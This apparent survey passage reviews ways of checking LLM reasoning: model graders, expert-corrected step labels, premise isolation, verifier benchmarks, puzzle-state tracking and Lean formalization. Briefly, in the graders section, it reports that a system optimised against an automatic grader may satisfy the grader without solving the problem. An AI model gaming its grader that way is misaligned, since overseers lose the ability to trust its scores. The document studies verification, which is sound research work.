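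Models have improved as graders. In *Proof or Bluff?*, o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9. On 292 proofs from the *Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time, close to the rate at which two humans agreed. But of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested on their own proofs, three judged those proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. o3 was 77% accurate on its own proofs and 85–88% accurate on the others.

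Giving the model judges a reference solution barely helped. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.0%, and no other frontier model gained more than about three points. This agrees with Ling and colleagues' finding that knowing the right answer rarely helps a model locate faulty steps. Even with a reference solution, the model still has to notice the error, which is much of the difficulty.

Automatic marks can also be misleading when a system has had a chance to optimise for them. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between an automatic grader's marks and human marks, but warns that the grader can be less accurate on proofs written by AI. It suggests that when the two marks disagree, the system may have found a way to satisfy the grader without solving the problem.

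### Kinds of error and the order of steps

Petrov and colleagues recorded the first mistake in each failed solution. The most common was flawed logic, often a crucial step that the model called trivial. Miscalculation was rare for most models. In IneqMath, averaged over 29 models, the judges found logical gaps in 85.0% of solutions, conclusions drawn from a few examples in 59.7%, improper rounding in 26.9% and miscalculation in 6.8%. The last figure is probably too low, because the precision and recall reported for the miscalculation judge suggest that it often misses arithmetic errors.

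An error can be confined to one short step. In one problem from the *Open Proof Corpus*, a, b and c are positive numbers with product 1, and S is the sum of their cube roots. DeepSeek-R1 correctly showed that a certain expression is at least 3 − S/3 and that S is at least 3, then concluded that the expression is at least 2. But 3 − S/3 gets smaller as S increases, so these two facts don't prove the conclusion. The steps are in a natural order and each uses the one before.

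None of these studies computed an ordering statistic. The last column of the table is therefore analysis and not an experimental result.

| Error | Example | Could the order of the steps reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified generalisation | Grok 3 mini checked special triangles, then asserted the result for every acute triangle | Sometimes. Examples followed directly by a general conclusion are suspicious, but a valid proof that checks every case on a short list looks the same |
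| Skipped case | A proof about all whole numbers treats only the even ones | No. The steps that remain are in order, and only the problem shows that one is missing |
| Misread condition | A model reads 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) as 7 × (5 + 9) + 7 | No. The chain is a correct solution to a different problem |
| Circular step | A proof assumes the claim it is meant to establish | Sometimes, if a reasoning graph shows a step that nothing supports |
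| Reversed inequality | DeepSeek-R1's bound of 2 | No. Changing the sign leaves the order and the links as they were |
| Invented theorem | Gemini 2.5 Pro cited sources that the graders could not find | Rarely. A real theorem enters the proof in the same way |

If a program links each step only to earlier ones, its graph can't contain a loop, even when the reasoning is circular. The circular assumption instead appears as an unsupported step near the start, much like a fact taken from the problem. The only way to tell that it restates the conclusion is to read it.

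The wording of a chain sometimes reveals more than the order of its steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited one geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in over 15 solutions, many of them unrelated to geometry, and always where it seemed to be stuck. That clue is specific to one model, and a developer could remove it without improving the proofs.

Ospanov and colleagues' 48 solutions would suit a direct test of ordering statistics, because each comes from a correct proof that it could be compared with.

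### Coherent chains and confident chains

A chain's coherence is evidence about whether its answer is correct. For *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025), Do, Hwang and colleagues recruited six mathematics education experts to label every step in 200 solutions by older models such as MetaMath and WizardMath. Three experts labeled each solution, marking whether each step addressed the problem and whether it followed from the steps before it. Earlier annotators had marked whether the solutions were correct, and half of the solutions contained an invalid step.

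Among the flawed GSM8K solutions, those whose steps were all relevant and coherent reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the rest. Researchers who scored only answers would therefore count about half of the flawed solutions that a coherence filter accepted as successes. (There were only about 50 flawed GSM8K solutions, so the percentages are rough.)

Ranking chains by a model's confidence can favour worse reasoning. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 chains per problem from nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and ranked the chains by the model's token probabilities. GPT-4o-mini, which had access to the correct answers, rated the reasoning on a five-point scale. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings for 78% of 500 samples.

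For Phi-4-Reasoning, average quality fell from 81.5 out of 100 among the most confident half of the chains to 69.7 among the most confident tenth. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it rose from 85.7 to 88.5. Yet the two models' most confident chains were right about equally often, 79.3% and 77.1% of the time. Phi's scores may be low partly because many of its confident chains had a short solution surrounded by degenerate text.

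### Correcting a model's labels with a few expert ones

Expert grading is too expensive to apply to every step. In LUCID, published in November 2026, a cheap model labels every step, experts label a sample, and the expert labels are used to correct the estimates from the model's labels. Murugaboopathy and colleagues tested it on 594,690 steps from PRM800K. Human annotators had already labelled all of these steps, so the researchers could hide most of the labels and compare the corrected estimates with the results from the full set. They counted neutral steps as unsound.

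GPT-5-mini, the cheap model, was too strict overall, rating 83.1% of steps sound compared with 91.3% for the annotators. It was 2.7 points too lenient in the first fifth of a chain but 32.2 points too strict in the last fifth, where it rated 59.9% of steps sound and the annotators accepted 92.1%.

Someone with only GPT-5-mini's ratings would conclude that reasoning gets worse towards the end of a chain, but the change was mostly in the grading. More ratings from the same model would repeat the pattern. A few hundred expert labels on late steps would be enough to show whether the reasoning or the grading had changed.

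The same bias can distort step-order statistics. Suppose a computation is followed by another computation in 6,000 pairs of neighbouring steps and by a verification in 4,000. The cheap model rates both steps sound in 3,600 of the first group and 3,200 of the second. Going by its ratings, when both steps are sound, a computation is followed by another computation 53% of the time.

Suppose experts label a random tenth of the pairs. Among 600 computation pairs, the model accepts 360 and the experts 510. Each labelled pair stands for ten, so the corrected count is 3,600 + 10 × (510 − 360) = 5,100. Among 400 verification pairs, the model accepts 320 and the experts 340, so the corrected count is 3,200 + 10 × (340 − 320) = 3,400. The corrected share of computation pairs is 5,100/8,500, or 60%.

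In general, the corrected value for a pair is

Ã = μ̂ + (b/π)(A − μ̂).

Here A is 1 if the experts find both steps sound and 0 otherwise, and μ̂ is the predicted value of A. π is the chance that a pair is in the expert sample, and b is 1 for pairs in the sample and 0 for the rest. In the example, μ̂ is the cheap model's verdict. LUCID instead trains a second model to predict the experts' verdict from the rating and features such as step type. Because the researchers choose π, the estimate approaches the right value as the sample grows, even if poor predictions make it noisier.

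With 1,000 labelled pairs, the correction removed nearly two-thirds of the error in the estimated transitions between sound steps. The uncorrected ratings undercounted moves into computation and inference, and overcounted moves into strategy. In a separate test, Murugaboopathy and colleagues estimated how features of a step relate to its soundness. With 200 labels, adding the model's ratings cut the error to about a seventh of what it was with the labels alone. The advantage disappeared at around 1,200 labels.

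A corrected average doesn't identify which steps are wrong. To improve individual verdicts, LUCID describes the bias to the model in plain words and has it grade again. On 1,000 new steps, the gap between the model's and the annotators' acceptance rates shrank from 7.8 points to 0.9, and accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%, still below the 91.6% from accepting every step. On an equal mix of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, so the model had become more lenient without getting much better at telling sound steps from unsound ones.

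The correction can make results worse. On a balanced set of web-browsing actions, where GPT-5-mini's overall rate was already within 0.4 points, describing its bias would have widened the gap to 38.6 points. To prevent this, LUCID skips the correction when the expert-labelled sample shows no clear bias, and undoes it if a second expert-labelled sample shows no improvement.

### When the answer key is wrong

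An answer key can contain mistakes too. Dekoninck and colleagues let their judges report errors in the reference solutions, and they told a model assisting with the grading that those solutions could be wrong.

If the key is wrong and a model's answer is right, a grader who relies on the key will mark the answer wrong. Such cases make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong as models improve. Suppose 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model's errors are unrelated to the key's. If the model is right 70% of the time, only about 4% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If it is right 98% of the time, about half of them are, so someone has to check both derivations to find out whether the key or the model is wrong.

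Step labels have the same weakness. LUCID corrects a model's ratings towards those of human annotators, so if the annotators consistently accept a certain kind of bad step, the corrected estimates will also count it as acceptable. Murugaboopathy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this by itself, and suggest comparing several groups of annotators.

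## Tests of checking each inference

### Showing a verifier only what a step uses

The direct alternative to an ordering statistic is to ask whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. The obvious way to do this is to show a language model the whole chain and ask whether it is correct, but in 2023 this barely worked. Ling, Fang and colleagues, in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), gave GPT-3.5-turbo 50 valid chains and 50 flawed ones from each of six datasets. On GSM8K, it accepted 98% of the valid chains but caught only 4% of the flawed ones. (This is not the team behind CRAFT.)

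Ling, Fang and colleagues suspected that the model was distracted by lines that had no bearing on the step in question. Their remedy was premise isolation. The model that solves the problem first lists the facts in the question as numbered lines. It then numbers its own steps and states which earlier lines each one relies on. A verifier sees only those lines and the step, and answers yes or no. The chain passes if every step passes. In this format, the 105 chain might read:

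1. The expression is 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7).
2. From 1: 5 + 9 = 14.
3. From 2: 7 × 14 = 98.
4. From 3: 98 + 7 = 105.

For line 3, the verifier is given only 5 + 9 = 14 and 7 × 14 = 98. Both equations are true, so the step may well pass. The mistake is in an unstated claim, that the whole expression now equals 98 + 7. If line 3 stated this claim and cited line 1, the verifier could compare it with 7 × (14 + 7) and reject it. Premise isolation therefore works only if each step states its full claim and cites everything it relies on, and the model that made the mistake also writes the citations.

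Narrower checks miss this error too. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) tests each step for relevance, correct arithmetic and contradictions with earlier steps. To check the arithmetic, a program extracts the equation and computes both sides, so 7 × 14 = 98 passes. The paper describes its three conditions as necessary but not sufficient. The checks can still help to choose between chains. Falcon-40B-Instruct, an early open model, wrote 40 chains for each GSM8K problem. A random chain had the right answer 29.2% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the chain to which the model assigned the highest probability and 45.9% for the chain that scored highest on a combination of that probability and the three checks.

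*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) applies premise isolation to long proofs. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and short argument. It then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. In one olympiad proof, an early lemma showed that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero members of the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The module check caught this mismatch, which is easy to miss when the two lemmas are pages apart.

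Barkallah and colleagues compared the module check with a judge that reads the whole proof. Both used GPT-5.4 mini, and a step counted as flagged if any of eight runs flagged it. On 200 olympiad-level proofs with human step labels, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the module check raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, the module check also found more of the errors. Rewriting a proof into modules can change the argument, so an optional stage compares the modules with the original proof and repairs any differences.

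### Benchmarks for verifiers

Measuring a verifier's accuracy requires labeled steps. REVEAL, an early labeled dataset by Jacovi and colleagues, contains 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps from three models, including GPT-3. The questions mostly concern general knowledge. Verifiers built on GPT-3, PaLM 2 and smaller classifiers had the most trouble with steps that draw an inference. Of the 1,250 such steps, 1,063 were correct, so a verifier that accepted all of them would have been 85% accurate. People found these steps hard too, and the annotators' agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

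Later benchmarks focus on mathematics. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on several of these: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the four is its developer's strongest model as of December 2026.

| Benchmark | Material and task | Source of labels | Scores of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
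| *ProcessBench* | 3,400 solutions, from grade-school to olympiad level; find the earliest error | Human experts | 79.8–84.9 (harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and flawed solutions) |
| *PRMBench* (2025) | 6,216 cases; a language model planted errors in correct solutions; find the earliest error | The planted errors, with human checks | 47.1–48.6% |
| *Hard2Verify* | 200 olympiad-level solutions by frontier models from 2025; judge every step | Human experts | 81.0–86.0% (average of accuracy on correct and flawed solutions) |
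| *LeanPRM-Bench* | 200 proofs, half of them flawed; judge every step | A proof checker and a reviewing model | 71.7–80.3% of proofs with every step labelled correctly |

The rows use different measures, so they do not rank the benchmarks by difficulty. The *PRMBench* scores also do not use that benchmark's usual measure, and they are suspiciously close together. A 4-billion-parameter model that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained as a verifier scored 47.4% on *PRMBench*, about the same as the commercial models, but was 8 to 13 points behind them on *Hard2Verify*. Something other than mathematical ability may be limiting the *PRMBench* scores, such as disagreement about where a planted error begins.

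Planting errors makes labelling easier because the location of each error is already known. But planted errors may not resemble the ones models make, as *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out. If someone changes a single step of a correct solution, the later steps may contradict it, which can help the verifier find the error. The 105 chain has no such contradiction, because every step after the mistake is consistent with it.

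Pandit and colleagues therefore collected errors that models had made naturally. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent competition problems, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in the solutions. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, followed from an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong.

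Of the 29 verifiers tested, the weak ones accepted nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on right and wrong steps had an average of 54.3% and a harmonic mean of 18.4%, which implies that it accepted about 98% of the right steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, had done well at finding the earliest error on *ProcessBench*, scoring 78.3, but it scored 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*.

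A common failure was accepting a claim without enough support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and treated it as true everywhere. The human annotators caught the error, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

GPT-5 was the best verifier in 2025, with an average accuracy of 86.5% on steps and 89.7% on whole solutions. The 2026 models in the table scored lower on whole solutions, but they used a different prompt, so the comparison doesn't show whether verifiers have improved. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that the accuracy of all six models it tested was sensitive to the prompt. Smaller open models were up to about 10% less accurate than frontier models and up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. With better prompting, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro.

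Verifiers can also reject valid reasoning because it is unusual. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on linear equations, for which a program can label every step exactly. Models that judged standard solutions well often failed on valid solutions that took another route, particularly when asked to locate the first invalid step. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that frontier models still miss critical errors in advanced proofs, and that the models best at writing such proofs are not always best at checking them.

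### How a verifier's mistakes add up

Checking a chain step by step gives a verifier many chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps and its errors are independent. It then accepts only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of valid 20-step chains. To accept 90% of them, it could reject only about one valid step in 190.

Acceptance by such a strict verifier is still some evidence that a chain is valid. If the verifier also catches 80% of wrong steps, and half of the chains contain exactly one wrong step while the rest contain none, it accepts a flawed chain with probability 0.2 × 0.95¹⁹, or 7.5%. About 83% of the chains it accepts are then valid, but it accepts only 22% of all chains.

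Real verifiers seem to do better than this calculation suggests, because their wrong rejections cluster in the same solutions. The scores from Pandit and colleagues imply that GPT-5 accepted at most 94% of right steps, and the solutions averaged 9.3 steps. If its errors were independent, it would have accepted fewer than 60% of the fully correct solutions. Its scores on whole solutions imply that it accepted at least 86%. Correct solutions may be shorter, but that would explain the difference only if they averaged fewer than three steps.

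Majority voting reduces mistakes when the verdicts err independently. If three independent verdicts are each wrong on 5% of valid steps, the majority is wrong on 0.7%, and 86% of valid 20-step chains pass. But repeated verdicts from one model probably share its mistakes. When Pandit and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a majority vote over 4 to 16 quick verdicts was hardly better than a single one, while letting the model reason for longer before one verdict raised its harmonic mean from 59.7 to 70.9. *Beyond the Answer Key* found that voting could even amplify systematic errors.

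Barkallah and colleagues combine runs in the opposite way, rejecting a proof if any run finds an error. Each extra run can only add objections, so this catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

### A verifier with the writer's blind spot

A verifier that misreads the parentheses as the writer did will accept the whole 105 chain, and a different model may well make the same mistake. In one set of runs on *LeanPRM-Bench*, all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of 200 proofs. Each model had an error rate of roughly 20–28%, so if their errors were independent, the expected number of proofs mislabelled by all four would be less than one.

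Some of those 26 proofs may have the wrong labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write every step both in ordinary language and in the formal language of the proof checker Lean. They labelled the first step whose formal version failed, and every step after it, as wrong. A second model tried to screen out cases where only the formal version was at fault. In an audit of the wider dataset, Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, and judged 13 in each class to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues accept that most of these were correct steps that failed only because of how they were formalized. Someone would have to read the 26 proofs to find out whether the models or the labels were wrong.

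Pandit and colleagues saw a similar problem when models checked their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in those by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot.

### Comparing a chain with corrupted versions

One way to reduce a model's bias towards its own writing is to make it choose between two things it wrote. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) cut a chain after one of its steps and have the model write a second continuation with a deliberate fault, such as a wrong operation or a missing step. The model then judges which continuation follows better from the shared opening. Because the model wrote both, bias towards its own style should not favour either.

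The share of comparisons that the original wins, F, is meant to measure how coherent the steps are. A second number, C, comes from asking the model several times whether the chain leads to the right answer and averaging the probabilities it gives to "yes", counting each "no" answer as zero. The chain's score is F × C, which can be calculated without an answer key. If the original wins five of six comparisons and C is 0.9, the score is 0.75.

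Sun and colleagues tested FACT-E with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, MATH-500 and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They used it to choose one of several chains and scored the final answer. On MATH-500 with GPT-4o-mini, the chosen chain gave the right answer 86.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a majority vote, but the average advantage across all twelve combinations of model and dataset was only 0.8 points. A version that needs less computation, because it cuts the chain at three random places, averaged a 1.2-point advantage, so the full version's extra comparisons seem to add little.

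These results don't show how well FACT-E finds invalid steps, because the main tests had no step labels. Beating a corrupted version is also a weak requirement. Suppose the 105 chain is cut after 5 + 9 = 14 and the corrupted continuation begins with 7 × 14 = 92. The original beats it, although both continuations multiply too early. If the corrupted continuation began with 14 + 7 = 21 instead, a model that had misread the parentheses would still prefer its original.

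A low score doesn't necessarily indicate an error either. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a chain scored 0.596 even though it contains a correct explanation of why 1 raised to a huge power is 1. The chain also includes the irrelevant rule for raising a number to the power of 0.

### Tracking the state of a puzzle

For some problems, a program can keep a record of what the chain has established and test each new step against it. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for three kinds of puzzle: working out who lives in which house from a list of clues (ZebraLogic), combining given numbers to make 24 (the 24 Game), and finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal (PlanBench).

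A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, first translates each step into one of seven operations, such as deriving a fact, assuming something or rejecting an assumption. The translation was at least 89% accurate on each task. An ordinary program then maintains a tree with a branch for each assumption and records which facts hold on each branch. A derived fact that doesn't follow from that record and the puzzle's rules counts as an unsupported deduction.

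In one ZebraLogic chain, step 90 contradicted an assumption made at step 66. A process reward model, trained to score individual steps, missed this and instead flagged step 112, which correctly withdrew the assumption. To catch the error, a checker has to know at step 90 that the assumption made 24 steps earlier is still in force.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested ARBOR on reasoning chains from Qwen3-8B and had four annotators review the flagged steps. The annotators confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions that ARBOR flagged. ARBOR had flagged 80% of all the unsupported deductions they confirmed, including those flagged only by other methods. For the process reward model, both figures were 9%. When Qwen3-8B derived something that the puzzle didn't allow, its later checking caught the error in fewer than a third of cases.

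ARBOR flags every failing step, so the earliest unsupported deduction is where the reasoning first went wrong. A similar program for arithmetic would catch the error in the 105 chain. After 5 + 9 = 14, its record would be 7 × (14 + 7), and the only operation available would be 14 + 7.

The method applies only to problems with a finite set of possible states and answers that a program can verify, so Li, Wang and colleagues exclude mathematical proofs and open-ended reasoning. Each new kind of puzzle also needs its own rules, and the translation has been validated only on the Qwen3 family. Some of ARBOR's other checks, such as whether the chain abandoned a promising branch, use the puzzle's solution. A program that can solve the puzzle has in effect produced an answer key, so users need the method least for judging answers in these cases, though it still helps explain a failure.

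### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker applies the same idea to any argument that can be written in a formal language. In Lean, a statement lists its assumptions and conclusion, and the program checks the steps of the proof against fixed rules. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Unlike a model verifier, Lean doesn't become less reliable as proofs get longer, and its reliability doesn't depend on what kinds of error the model that wrote the proof tends to make.

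A prover, a program or model that searches for proofs, may prove a formalised step, disprove it, or fail to do either. If it does neither, the step remains unchecked, because even a true statement can be too hard for the prover.

In the running example, the statement given to Lean has to include the whole expression with its parentheses. Lean would accept 7 × 14 = 98 because it is true, but it would reject any proof that 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) equals 98 + 7. If the translation leaves out the outer parentheses, the claim becomes 7 × (5 + 9) + 7 = 98 + 7, and Lean would accept a valid proof of it even though the original step is wrong.

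### Errors that disappear in translation

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured in *FaithformBench* how often translation into Lean hides or creates errors. They took 12,784 steps from 1,179 *ProcessBench* solutions that human experts had found free of errors. GPT-5.2 changed each step slightly to make it false, and a panel of three models judged 97.8% of the changes successful. Eight systems then translated both versions of each step, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove or refute the translated statements.

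If the prover can prove the translation of a false step, the system has silently corrected the error. If it can refute the translation of a valid step, the system has introduced one. Cornish and colleagues combine these rates with the rate at which a system produces no usable translation:

unfaithful share ≥ ½ × (valid steps refuted) + ½ × (false steps proved) + (no usable translation).

For example, if the prover refutes 4% of the valid steps and proves 20% of the false ones, and 10% of translations are unusable, at least 22% of the translations are unfaithful. The actual share could be higher, because the prover can fail and a translation can be true or false for the wrong reason.

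In one example, a step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and reached a conclusion containing 51 instead of the correct 45. Kimina, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this kind of translation, translated the step with x as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable. When Kimina translated the version with 45, it correctly made x a real number.

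All four systems trained for translation had high rates of silent correction. Goedel, which handled valid steps best, also proved the most false steps on the three harder sets of problems. Its training rewards statements that can be proved, which may teach it to repair faulty steps. The four general models (Qwen Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7) silently corrected fewer errors. Silent correction is the worst kind of mistranslation for someone checking a chain, because it affects the steps that the check is supposed to catch.

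Other studies have found unfaithful translations even where people had reason to trust them. *Ground False* audited 367 formal statements in ProofNet, a reference benchmark, and judged 28% of them mathematically false and a further 27% unfaithful to the original text in some other way. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) report that 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. They describe four common kinds of change: confusing "for every x there is a y" with "there is one y that works for every x", dropping an assumption, changing how general the conclusion is, and changing the type of a number.

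A valid formal proof doesn't show that the formal statement matches the original problem. *ProofGate* rechecked 635 Lean proofs written by two models and found no gaps or unauthorised axioms. But an automatic comparison rated 15.2% of one model's formal statements on a standard test as not matching the original problems.

A translation can be checked to a degree without a reference. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into formal language, back into ordinary language and into formal language again. A program then tests whether the two formal versions are logically equivalent. They tried this on parts of two Texas legal codes. A mismatch points to a translation error, but the two versions can also match because both contain the same error. If the first translation drops the outer parentheses from the running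 example, the later ones will probably preserve the wrong expression.

Translation errors are easier to rule out when establishing a theorem than when judging a particular chain of thought. To trust the theorem, a mathematician only has to compare its final statement and definitions with the usual ones, because Lean has checked the proof. The formal proof can also depart from the written one wherever the written one is wrong. To judge whether a particular chain is valid, however, someone has to translate every step faithfully, including any that are wrong.

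### Comparing the three approaches

| | Ordering filters | Model verifiers | Formal checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Usually none to compute the statistic; graded chains to choose or test a threshold | None to prompt an existing model; step labels to measure its errors, and usually to train one | None for the proof; someone has to compare the formal statements with the text |
| Cost | About five times the tokens of a single chain for Zhao's entropy filter; more if a model has to tag steps or draw graphs | One model call per chain, or one or more per step with premise isolation | Usually the highest, since it requires a translation and a search for a proof |
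| Errors missed | Confident errors, and wrong steps in a normal-looking order | Unsupported claims, subtle errors and errors that the verifier shares with the writer | Errors that disappear in translation |
| Domains covered | Any chain that a program can divide into steps, but thresholds may not transfer | Any subject the verifier understands, though most tests use mathematics | Mathematics, logic and other subjects with precise rules |

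Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues combined these approaches. They used Lean to label 152,005 steps, then trained Qwen3-4B to judge the ordinary-language versions, so the verifier works without formal translation. On *LeanPRM-Bench*, it labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of proofs, compared with 48.2% before training. The same amount of training on human labels from PRM800K gave 60.3%.

On *ProcessBench*, the order was reversed, with scores of 83.0 after training on human labels and 74.9 after training on Lean's. The two kinds of label can differ when a step is true but has too little justification. Lean rejects the step if its formal version fails to check, but *ProcessBench* counts the missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity.
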